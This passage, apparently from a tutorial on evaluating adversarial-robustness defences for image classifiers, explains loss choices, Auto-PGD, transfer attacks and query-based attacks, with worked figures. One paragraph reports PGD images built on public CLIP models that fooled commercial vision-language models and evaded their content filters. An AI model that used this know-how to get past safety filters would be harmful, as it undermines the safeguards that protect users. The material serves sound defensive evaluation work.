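In every row, the attacker had access to all the network's parameters and exact gradients. The Pang network fell from 89.48% to 0.00% because the attacker tried to maximise a different objective. The targeted attack also had nine runs against one, which could account for part of the difference. The extra runs cannot be the main reason, because the last two rows use the same number of runs and steps and show almost the same drop.

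Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% and Atzmon and colleagues 43.17%, both lower than the cross-entropy figures, so both teams had used something better than plain cross-entropy. But an evaluator who knew only the cross-entropy result would have had no reason to doubt it, because it came from a strong, modern attack with full access to the model.

Cross-entropy is still useful against randomised defences, where Croce and Hein found it the best of their losses. This is probably because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the label has flipped, so the image is more likely to remain misclassified when the random numbers change.

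### Losses that correct for numerical error

Since 2020, researchers have tried to repair cross-entropy rather than replace it. Yunrui Yu and Cheng-zhong Xu proposed a loss in 2023 called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It divides the logits by the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{MIFPE} = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}},\, y\right), \qquad T = 1$$

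The attack divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, and treats that gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Logits of 600, 400, 100 and 0 become 3, 2, 0.5 and 0, which give the correct class a probability of 0.67 and leave a gradient large enough for the attack to use.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the value of T that minimises the relative error from rounding. Rounding adds an error of limited size, so the relative error is smallest where the useful part of the gradient is largest. The attack therefore uses the T that maximises this part for the current logits, recalculating it at every step. On the Atzmon network, 100 steps of PGD left 79.12% accuracy with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR, 40.15% with MIFPE, 40.12% with the new version and 40.07% with CW.

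The original MIFPE therefore provides nearly all of the benefit, and the optimal T adds a few hundredths of a percentage point on most networks. Both versions also improved on cross-entropy by about 2 to 3 points on many CIFAR-10 networks that show no obvious masking. Yu and colleagues attribute this to numerical error too, but that is less certain, because rescaling the logits would change how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class even with perfect arithmetic.

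Attacks can also miss adversarial examples for reasons other than numerical error. On one CIFAR-10 network trained to enlarge its margins, accuracy was 47.05% under attack with the MIFPE loss, while the lowest known figure was 39.76%. Evaluators can add MIFPE to CW and DLR with little extra work. Computing the loss in double precision also helps, since probabilities then round to zero only when the largest logit leads by about 745.

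### Auto-PGD

The step size can also weaken an attack. An attack with large steps crosses the permitted region quickly but overshoots the peaks of the loss, while one with small steps can get stuck at the first peak it reaches. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stop improving after a few iterations, so a large number of iterations is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

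Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is 16 on the 0–255 scale in the running example, and halves it when progress slows. Each move combines 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move, so the image keeps some momentum. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

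- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. At the first review, this means 16 or fewer out of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD returns to the best image found so far and searches around it. It can also use random restarts, which begin the whole attack again from a new random point. The only setting left to choose for each run is the number of steps.

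Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD with fixed step sizes on 43 networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. The average gains were modest. With DLR, Auto-PGD reduced the networks' average accuracy to 48.53%, compared with 50.47% for the version of PGD that most often did best. Changing the loss had a larger effect, as Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left average accuracy at 54.00%. An evaluator with little time should try a second loss before tuning the step size.

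### Minimum-distance attacks

PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget, whereas a minimum-distance attack looks for the closest adversarial example and so estimates the second of the two robustness measures. The original Carlini–Wagner attack does this by minimising the distance plus a constant times a loss that penalises correct classification, and it repeats the search to find a good constant.

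The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) approaches the problem geometrically. It treats the boundary between the correct class and another class as if it were flat and estimates how far away it is. If the correct logit leads by m, and the gradient of that lead has entries $g_i$, the flat boundary lies at an ℓ∞ distance of

$$\frac{m}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

If the lead is 2 and the absolute gradient values sum to 100, the estimated distance is 0.02, which is within a budget of 0.031. The real boundary is curved, so FAB repeats the estimate from new points. The targeted version targets one wrong class at a time, which keeps the computation manageable on data sets with many classes.

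FAB uses the gradients of the logits and never computes the probabilities, so it avoids the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy. In Croce and Hein's tests, it reduced the Pang network's accuracy to 0.00% and the Atzmon network's to 40.73%, slightly below the 41.16% of the targeted DLR attack. However, on one network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, FAB failed on every image, while the targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 32.34%. FAB also works poorly against randomised defences, because it returns images that lie almost exactly on the boundary, where a small random change in the classifier can undo the misclassification.

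One run of these attacks gives results for every budget. The evaluator sorts the images by the distance found and counts how many fall within each budget. With PGD, the evaluator must run the attack again at each budget or search for the smallest budget that works for each image.

### Checking that the search has converged

The simplest way to check whether an attack has converged is to double the number of iterations. If the attack then succeeds on more images, it had not converged. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting attack success against iterations, at least for a few inputs, and continuing until the curve is flat. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they expect the curve to flatten within 100 to 1,000 iterations at a step size of 1, although they cite a case in which researchers needed a million. Smaller steps and larger perturbation budgets both require more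 iterations.

The step size can change a network's measured robustness even when the attack runs for many iterations. Croce and Hein ran PGD with the DLR loss on a network by Wang and Zhang (2019), using 100 iterations and five random starts for each step size. Accuracy was 61.4% with steps of ε/10, 53.8% with ε/4 and 38.2% with 2ε. On most other networks, steps of 2ε were less effective than smaller ones. Croce and Hein suspect that the loss of such defences is too irregular for ordinary gradient steps, and that huge steps succeed because they act as a partly informed random search. If very large steps work best, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking.

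Random starts help because the loss has many peaks. Carlini and colleagues report that starting away from the original image can reduce the distance needed by about 10%, and that using at least ten starts has proved effective.

The evaluator should also run both targeted and untargeted versions of an attack. A targeted attack may find adversarial examples that an untargeted one misses, because an untargeted attack often just lowers the correct class's score, while a targeted attack raises the score of one particular wrong class. In theory, targeting cannot help, since any successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. With the DLR loss, however, Croce and Hein's targeted attack did better than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks for colour images, in one case reducing accuracy to 35.93% instead of 48.41%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the untargeted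 version was usually slightly better.

Passing these checks with one loss is not enough. On the Atzmon network, all six fixed-step versions of PGD and Auto-PGD left exactly 78.94% accuracy with cross-entropy. The attacks agreed because none of them had a usable gradient, but an evaluator who varied only the step size would have taken the agreement as perfect convergence. Trying a second loss or counting the zeros in the gradient would have revealed the problem.

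Raising the perturbation budget is another way to detect a faulty attack. The attack's success rate should rise with the budget, and the network's accuracy should eventually fall to the level of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so if a network still seems accurate under attack at that budget, the attack is almost certainly faulty.

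### What the path of an attack reveals

Evaluators often plot the loss at each step of PGD to see whether the attack is working, but networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compares a small network trained on clean images with two adversarially trained versions, one trained at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. The networks were tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. At a test budget of 0.2, the two adversarially trained networks had 8.35% and 68.24% robust accuracy, but their average loss curves were very similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440.

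Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so one would expect similar curves.

Durgule's result on gradient direction is more convincing. Durgule measured how closely the gradients at successive steps agreed, where 1 means the same direction. At the first step, agreement averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network with less consistent gradients was more robust at both budgets, so smooth, stable gradients are not a sign of robustness.

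Durgule also recorded the step at which each image was first misclassified and found that this separated the networks best. That is partly true by definition, since robust accuracy is the share of images not misclassified in any of the 20 steps. The record is still useful for checking convergence. If many images are first misclassified in the last few steps, a longer attack would probably have caused more misclassifications.

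### Whether the code is any good

An evaluator who chooses a good attack can still run a poor implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, drawn from six public libraries and the original authors' code. It used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks and allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

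They scored each attack by its "optimality". For every image, they took the smallest distance at which any of the attacks succeeded, which gives the best known curve of accuracy against budget. An attack scores 100% if its own curve matches this one and 0% if it never succeeds within the range. The final score is an average over the networks. Scores are relative to the attacks tested, so an adversarial example that all of them missed would not lower any attack's score.

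For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and FGSM scored 62.9%, even though the benchmark let FGSM search over budgets. No top-ranked attack for any distance used a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so each one missed some closer adversarial examples that another attack found.

Differences between libraries could be as large as differences between attacks. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, which limit the sum of pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the original code and about 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced this gap to ART's default of five random starts, compared with one in the original. With five starts, the attack ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. The gap therefore depends partly on the benchmark's limit on passes, and extra random starts would normally make an attack stronger.

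For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code did much worse than the AdvLib library's version (39.1% against 97.0%). The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used DLR. A description of an Auto-PGD attack is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the loss, the number of starts and the library.

Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, including attacks that crashed on certain labels or starting points. Many implementations return the last image they reached instead of the best one, so they can discard a successful adversarial image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, warns against using library attacks without checking them first. A simple check is to run the same code on an undefended network at the same budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy should fall to about zero.

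### When a white-box attack fails

An attack can fail despite correct code, good gradients and full convergence if it optimises the wrong objective. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied defences that give a network an extra "dummy" output for each class, so a CIFAR-10 network has both "cat" and "dummy cat" outputs. Training steers adversarial images of cats towards "dummy cat", which counts as "cat" when the network is in use.

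A standard attack tries to raise some other output above "cat", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", which doesn't change the final answer. On one such network, accuracy was 60.64% under PGD, 63.10% under MIFPE and 71.72% under CW. MIFPE's correction for floating-point error didn't help because the gradients were already accurate. CW may have done worst because it concentrates on the highest output other than "cat", which here would usually be the dummy. Yu and colleagues then lowered "cat" and "dummy cat" together, giving more weight to whichever was higher. This reduced accuracy to 35.60% after 100 steps, and a longer version with specific targets reduced it to 26.42%.

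A failed white-box attack shows only that one search, with one loss and one group of settings, found no adversarial example. An attacker with less knowledge may still succeed, as happened with defensive distillation. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them, so the evaluator should check for such mistakes before crediting the defence.

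A white-box attack's failure becomes better evidence of robustness as the evaluator rules out other explanations. The evidence is much stronger if the same code defeats an undefended network, the result changes little under different losses, step sizes and targets, and the loss matches what counts as an error for the complete defence. Even then, the evidence comes only from attacks that use the same network's gradients.

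## Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the evaluator builds adversarial examples on a substitute model with useful gradients, then tests them on the defended model. This can reveal adversarial examples that direct attacks miss because the defended model's gradients are masked, as it did with defensive distillation.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, and they don't need to be very alike for an attack to carry over. Suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of the n pixel values in an image. All the weights have size m, but some differ in sign between the models. An attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that changes the first model's score. If the two models' signs agree on a share q of the pixels, the second model's score changes by

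$$\epsilon\, m\, n\,(2q - 1)$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with ε at 0.031, the first model's score moves by 95m. The second model's score doesn't move if the signs agree on half the pixels, but moves by 9.5m if they agree on 55% and by 19m if they agree on 60%. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by less than 2m. Slight agreement between two models therefore makes a transferred change much more effective than noise, though far less effective than a direct attack.

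Real networks are not linear, and there are many theories about what they share. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten. Several involve similarities between models, such as decision boundaries in similar places or gradients that point in similar directions. Another is that models trained on the same task rely on the same "non-robust features", which are patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. Djilani and colleagues point out that researchers mostly tested these theories with large perturbation budgets and undefended targets, so it is less clear how well they apply to strong defences.

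*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the idea of similarity more precise. It studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. To push the network from class j towards class k, the best change to input feature i is proportional to

$$v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j)$$

where each v is the direction that represents a feature. Rotating all the directions together leaves these products unchanged. Two networks can therefore have different internal values but the same best attack, provided their features have the same arrangement. In the paper's experiments, 98% of attacks transferred when correlations across the whole data set had given the models similar arrangements. This fell to 33% when the features were correlated only in pairs, and to 5% when they were uncorrelated.

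The kind of similarity that matters also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that one attack transferred best between detectors with the same backbone, the general image network on which a detector is built. For a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, shared pretraining and training data mattered more. Trying at least two different attacks on each substitute is therefore worthwhile.

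### Choosing the substitutes

Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute that is as similar to the defended model as possible and trained on the same data. In a white-box evaluation, the evaluator usually has four options:

- The base model, if the defence adds layers or processing to an existing network. This is often the closest match, because the two models share most of their weights.
- A similar model trained on the same data, if the defence changes the training itself. The evaluator can train the same architecture in the ordinary way.
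- A strong adversarially trained model, such as the network of Mądry and colleagues.
- An ensemble of several substitutes. The attack follows the gradient of their average loss, so the resulting change is less likely to depend on the quirks of one network.

Researchers disagree about how widely examples from adversarially trained substitutes transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that they work against many kinds of model, because adversarially trained networks rely on features of whole objects that most models also use. Djilani and colleagues found a narrower benefit. One attack they used, GHOST, creates variations of the substitute by modifying its skip connections. Using an adversarially trained substitute raised GHOST's success rate against a strongly defended ImageNet network from 0.53% to 8.16%, but lowered it against an undefended network from 49.36% to 17.95%. *Shared Vulnerabilities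 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that plain PGD examples transferred well among adversarially trained networks but poorly to other networks.

An evaluator should therefore use both ordinary and adversarially trained substitutes. Before the evaluation, the evaluator doesn't know whether the defended model behaves more like a robust network or an undefended one.

An attack on a defence that combines several models may need a substitute for each. Djilani and colleagues tested nine defences, one of which mixes a robust network with an ordinary one. That defence resisted AutoAttack best, but did worse than several of the others against many transfer attacks. They suspect this is because the attacks used ordinary substitutes, which resemble the ordinary half of the defence.

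### Building the examples

The evaluator can run any of the usual white-box attacks on the substitute, but should continue after the substitute's predicted label flips, to reach high confidence in the wrong label. An image that only just crosses the substitute's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the defended model's boundary. Minimum-distance attacks such as FAB are therefore a poor choice, because they stop close to the boundary.

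An attack can also overfit to the substitute by exploiting details that the defended model doesn't share. Momentum and input diversity are the best-known ways to reduce this overfitting.

Momentum replaces the gradient in PGD with a running total:

$$g^{(k+1)} = \mu\, g^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g^{(k+1)})\right)$$

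The attack divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values so that no single step dominates. The parameter μ sets how much of the previous running total the attack keeps. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is 3, then −1, then 2, in arbitrary units. Plain PGD moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ at 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time. The change of sign may come from a small bump in the substitute's loss that the defended model may not have.

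Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before the substitute processes it, using new random values at each step. The perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, which helps it generalize, just as varied training images help a classifier generalize. Since input diversity can weaken adversarial examples built on a robust substitute, the evaluator should run the attack both with and without it.

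Deciding when to stop is harder. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and reran some of them for longer than usual. The attacks succeeded on the substitutes almost immediately, but their success on the target often kept rising long afterwards. For one attack that combined momentum with input diversity, the success rate on the target rose from below 20% to nearly 80%. Against an adversarially trained network, however, another attack did best after about ten steps, even though the loss on the substitutes kept rising. Neither success nor loss on the substitutes is therefore a reliable signal to stop. In a white-box evaluation, an easy solution is to save each image after, for example, 10, 50, 100 and 300 steps and try every saved version.

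### Applying and scoring them

The evaluator runs the complete defended model on the saved images without changing them further. The two models may take pixel values on different scales, and a mistake in the conversion can make a good attack seem to fail. It helps to reload the saved images and check that the substitute still misclassifies them and that each one is within the perturbation budget.

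An image should count as robust only if the defended model classifies it correctly under every direct and transfer attack. Suppose a direct attack leaves 70 of 100 images correctly classified and a transfer attack leaves 75. The transfer attack succeeds on fewer images, as expected, but if those include 10 of the 70 that survived the direct attack, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and the direct attack missed an adversarial example for each of those 10. Carlini and colleagues advise examining such images to learn why the white-box attack failed.

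### The Stable Neural ODE case

A defence on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 shows how much a good substitute can change the result. Kang, Song and colleagues proposed it in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They took an existing adversarially trained network, froze all its weights except those in the final layer, and added a layer based on an ordinary differential equation (ODE).

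The base model has 92.23% accuracy on clean images and 66.58% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The extra layer raises these figures to 93.73% and 71.28%, an apparent gain of 4.7 points in robustness. RobustBench also lists a result that adds Auto-PGD examples transferred from the base model, which lowers the defended model's accuracy to 64.20%. On a test set of 10,000 images, the transferred examples therefore succeeded on 708 images where all four of AutoAttack's attacks had failed.

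The lowest known accuracy for the base model is 66.56%, so the defended model now has the lower figure. This removes the evidence that the extra layer helped, but it doesn't prove that the layer made the network less robust, since both figures are upper bounds.

Kang and colleagues had run their own transfer attack, using AutoAttack examples built on the base model. It left the defended model with 73.38% accuracy, compared with 71.28% for the direct attack. It is normally reassuring when the transfer attack is the weaker of the two, but judging from these totals alone, accuracy against both attacks combined could be anywhere from 44.66% to 71.28%, depending on how many images both attacks succeeded on.

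#### How the extra layer can block a direct attack

An ODE layer treats its input as a starting point that moves according to a differential equation for a fixed time, and it outputs the end point. Kang and colleagues designed the equation so that nearby starting points move towards the same stable resting point, which should cancel out small perturbations.

A version with a single number z shows how this can go wrong. Let z move according to dz/dt = z − z³, which has stable resting points at 1 for the correct class and −1 for a wrong one. If z starts at z₀, its value after time T is

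$$z(T) = \frac{z_0\, e^{T}}{\sqrt{1 + z_0^2\,(e^{2T} - 1)}}$$

Suppose the base network produces a z₀ of 0.3, and T is 5. The output is then 0.9998, and a small change to z₀ changes the output by only about 0.0017 times as much. This tiny gradient makes the model look very stable, but the layer removes no adversarial examples, because the label still flips when z₀ falls below zero, exactly as it would without the layer. If an attacker changes the image so that the base network produces −0.1, the layer turns this into −0.998, a confident wrong answer.

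Kang and colleagues' ODE layer works on many numbers at once, and their retrained final layer may move the decision boundary somewhat. But the defended model first processes an image with the same frozen weights as the base model, so a change that badly distorts the base model's internal values distorts the ODE layer's input in the same way.

A small gradient alone shouldn't stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs. But computers can solve most differential equations only approximately, and when the true gradient is tiny, approximation errors can change its signs. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) found that solvers with adaptive step sizes masked the gradients in a related design. PGD failed against models using these solvers, while a Carlini–Wagner attack and a gradient-free attack succeeded. The same numerical effect could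 plausibly explain the RobustBench result, though nobody seems to have shown that it does.

#### Warning signs in the original results

Kang and colleagues also added their layer to another network, adversarially trained with TRADES, and reported the results for each part of AutoAttack separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | TRADES network | With the ODE layer |
|---|---|---|
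| None (clean images) | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 56.08 | 70.90 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| FAB, targeted | 54.18 | 82.92 |
| Square (score-based) | 59.12 | 62.21 |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 53.69 | 57.76 |
| AutoAttack examples transferred from the TRADES network | – | 61.94 |

Square was the weakest of the four attacks on the original network but the strongest once the ODE layer was added. FAB, one of the best attacks on the original network, became almost useless. The transferred examples, which used no information about the layer, lowered accuracy more than any single attack run directly on the defended model. Each of these results suggests masked gradients, although the AutoAttack total of 57.76% looks like an ordinary improvement of four points.

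*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) reports a more reassuring comparison for another ODE-based defence. On MNIST, at the largest budget tested, accuracy was 64.9% under direct PGD and 89.3% on examples transferred from an undefended version. The paper concludes that the defence doesn't mask gradients. The gap is much wider than the two points in Kang and colleagues' comparison, but the paper used a single undefended substitute and compared only total accuracy. Adding a second, adversarially trained substitute and comparing the results image by image would make the conclusion much safer.

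### When a transfer attack fails

A transfer attack that succeeds within the budget counts against a robustness claim, even if the substitute model was poor. A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the substitute may have been too different from the defended model.

Djilani and colleagues' RobustBlack study shows how large this problem is. They ran 13 black-box attacks, nine of them pure transfer attacks, on two ResNet-50 ImageNet networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained. The budget was 4/255, and the substitutes were ordinary networks. LGV, a transfer attack that collects variations of the substitute's weights, succeeded on 90.11% of images against the undefended network but only 2.92% against the adversarially trained one. No black-box attack exceeded 17% on the latter, but AutoAttack, with full access, succeeded on 43.84%, so the network had many adversarial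 examples that the transfer attacks didn't find.

Running an attack for longer on the same substitutes made little difference. At a larger budget of 16/255, giving LGV five times as many steps raised its success rate against the adversarially trained network only from 15.16% to 16.39%. Adding robust substitutes helped more, even against a much stronger defence. There, BASES, an attack that uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each substitute in an ensemble, succeeded on 1.26% of images with only ordinary networks as substitutes and on 12.55% once robust ones were added. This was still only about half of AutoAttack's 25.98%.

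Djilani and colleagues also measured how closely the gradients of different models agreed on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets agreed more with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. An evaluator with white-box access can use the same measurement to compare possible substitutes, but low agreement could mean either that the substitute is a poor match or that the defence is masking its gradients.

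A useful control is to try the same examples on an undefended network other than the substitute. If they fail there too, the attack is probably faulty. If they succeed, the examples do transfer, but they may still be unsuitable for a robust target, as LGV's were.

Transfer from an undefended model is not a complete evaluation. DeepSec, an earlier testing platform, evaluated defences with examples built on undefended models, which Dong and colleagues list among its flaws. Such a test assumes an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying that attacker, and call resisting such an attacker a "bare-minimum" that doesn't suggest the defence will withstand other attacks.

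### Transfer as a threat to closed systems

In a white-box evaluation, a transfer attack checks the direct attacks, so the evaluator can use any substitute model, including the defended model's own base network. For a closed system, transfer may be the main threat, so the evaluation should measure what a real attacker could achieve, using only substitutes that the attacker could obtain or train. Trying several saved versions of an image and keeping the best is also realistic only if the attacker can query the system first.

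Suya and colleagues found that papers on black-box attacks make widely different assumptions about such matters and often leave them unclear. They propose four things to specify:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt
- what the target returns, which could be only a label, the confidence values of a few top classes, or all of them
- how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data
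- how much of this data the attacker has

Most of the transfer attacks they surveyed assume a substitute model trained on data very similar to the target's. A real attacker is more likely to have plenty of loosely related data, and they found no attack designed for that situation. Published success rates may therefore be too high for an attacker who doesn't know the training data, and too low for one who can build a better substitute by querying the target and copying much of its behaviour.

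Comparisons between attacks can be unfair for the same reason. One paper compared its new attack, which used four substitute models, with Square, which used none. The new attack needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for Square. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same advantage by first trying examples built on the four substitutes and running Square only on the images where these failed. Square's average fell to 117 queries, and its success rate was 100%, compared with 97.7% for the new attack.

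They also object to giving every attack the same number of steps, since some attacks take much longer per step. In one comparison, an attack that was slightly worse than another after 100 steps did better when both ran for the same time, because it was nearly twice as fast. For a closed system, running time is closer than the number of steps to what limits an attacker.

Transfer attacks already work on some deployed systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without knowing their architectures or weights. They ran ordinary PGD on an ensemble of public CLIP models, which represent images and text in a common form, and submitted the altered images to the commercial models. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models and hundreds of attempts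 to cause a false identification or evade a content filter.

These results look very different from RobustBlack's, although both studies used public substitutes. This may be because the targets in RobustBlack were adversarially trained to resist small changes, while the commercial models may not have been. The tasks and budgets also differ, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

Transfer to these systems also depends on what the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues made the models misrecognise images, and they argue that such attacks transfer because different models share basic visual representations. Images designed to make a model break its safety rules transfer much less reliably. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites an extensive attempt in which such images failed to transfer between models of a common type. A company that tested only images of this kind could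 therefore wrongly conclude that its model was safe from transfer attacks, even though images that cause misrecognition still worked. Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could test many altered images privately and publish only one that works.

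## Gradient-free attacks

A transfer attack can fail because the substitute model doesn't match the defended one well. Gradient-free attacks need no substitute. They submit altered images to the defended model and use its outputs to decide what to try next, without computing its gradients. Masked gradients therefore don't stop them. However, gradient-free attacks need far more queries than gradient attacks, and stopping them too early can make a fragile defence look strong.

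### Scores and hard labels

A score-based attack receives the model's confidence values, or its logits if the evaluator has them. Most such attacks search for alterations that lower the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The margin turns negative when the model makes a mistake, and until then it shows whether each alteration has brought the model closer to one. A hard-label attack receives only the predicted class. Most small alterations leave the class unchanged, so they provide little information unless the image is already close to the decision boundary.

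Some systems return scores for only the top few classes. Suya and colleagues adapted existing attacks to this setting and got the best results so far, but these were still worse than the results of hard-label attacks, which use only the predicted label. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so the worse results reflect the weakness of the attacks more than the safety of such systems. They are also a good reason to run a hard-label attack even when the model returns scores.

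(Suya and colleagues reserve "gradient-free" for attacks that don't even estimate a gradient. The wider sense used here includes attacks that estimate one from the model's outputs.)

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly, compare the two scores, and repeat this for every pixel value. ZOO, an early attack, uses this idea. A full estimate for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries, and the attack would need a new one at every step (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *GenAttack*), so ZOO updates only some of the pixel values at a time.

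Changing all the pixel values at once, in random directions, is much cheaper. With M as the margin, the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M(x+\delta v_i) - M(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a random direction, n is the number of directions and δ is the size of the test step. Each direction takes two queries. The attack then proceeds like PGD, using the estimate in place of the gradient to move the image in the direction that lowers the margin.

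The two best-known versions differ mainly in how they draw the directions. Natural evolution strategies (NES), the basis of the attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), draws each entry of a direction from a normal distribution. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues used, sets each entry to +1 or −1 at random.

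Suppose an image has only two pixel values and the true gradient of the margin is (3, −1), which the attacker doesn't know. The margin is 0.50 and δ is 0.01. Along the direction (1, 1), the two queries return margins of 0.52 and 0.48. The slope is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, so this direction contributes (2, 2). Along (1, −1), the margins are 0.54 and 0.46, so the slope is 4 and the contribution is (4, −4). The average of the two contributions is (3, −1), which equals the true gradient. To reduce the margin, the attack lowers the first pixel value and raises the second. With the direction (1, 1) alone, it would have moved the second value the wrong way.

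This saves no queries for two pixel values, because testing each separately also takes four. It saves queries on large images, where an attack can make progress with only a modest majority of the signs right. If a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 gradient entries all have the same size, SPSA gets about 61% of the signs right with 256 random directions (512 queries) and about 79% with 2,048 directions. In a linear model, a step using the signs from 256 directions changes the score by about 23% as much as a step with every sign right.

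The number of directions can determine the result of an evaluation. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network at a budget of 2/255 on 100 images, using up to 300 steps per image. The network's accuracy on clean images was 75%, and the table shows its accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29 | 30 | 72 |
| 512 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
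| 2,048 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An evaluator using SPSA with 256 estimates per step would have reported 29% robust accuracy for an undefended network. The same network would have seemed almost perfectly robust under ZOO.

### Random search: the Square Attack

An attack can also skip the gradient estimate and proceed by trial and error. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in the paper of that name, first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget. It then repeats three steps:

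1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each colour channel, move all the values inside the square to the top of their allowed ranges or all of them to the bottom, at random.
3. Query the model, and keep the new image only if the margin has fallen.

The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, much as Auto-PGD reduces its step size. With Croce and Hein's settings, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image start 29 pixels wide and are 4 pixels wide after 4,000 queries.

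Squares work well because the filters in most image networks process small square patches, so changing a whole patch in the same direction can change a filter's output a lot. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an undefended ImageNet network at a budget of 0.05. The attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, and 401 when it changed the same number of values scattered at random, each with its own random sign.

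The Square Attack compares only the margins before and after a large change to the image, so it works even if the gradient between the two images is zero or misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this by using ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5 to attack an MNIST network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes. The network kept 69.2% accuracy against PGD with one random start and 36.0% with 100 starts, but 2.4% against a single run of Square.

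Three other gradient-free attacks did much worse on the same network. Bandits left it with 32.4% accuracy, SimBA with 75.8% and SignHunter with 94.9%. Avoiding gradients is therefore not enough to make an attack strong, and an evaluator who had tried only SignHunter would have had no evidence that PGD missed adversarial examples.

GenAttack, from Alzantot and colleagues, searches for adversarial images with a genetic algorithm. It keeps a group of altered images, combines the most successful ones, adds random changes and repeats. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet network, it needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO.

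### The Boundary Attack's walk

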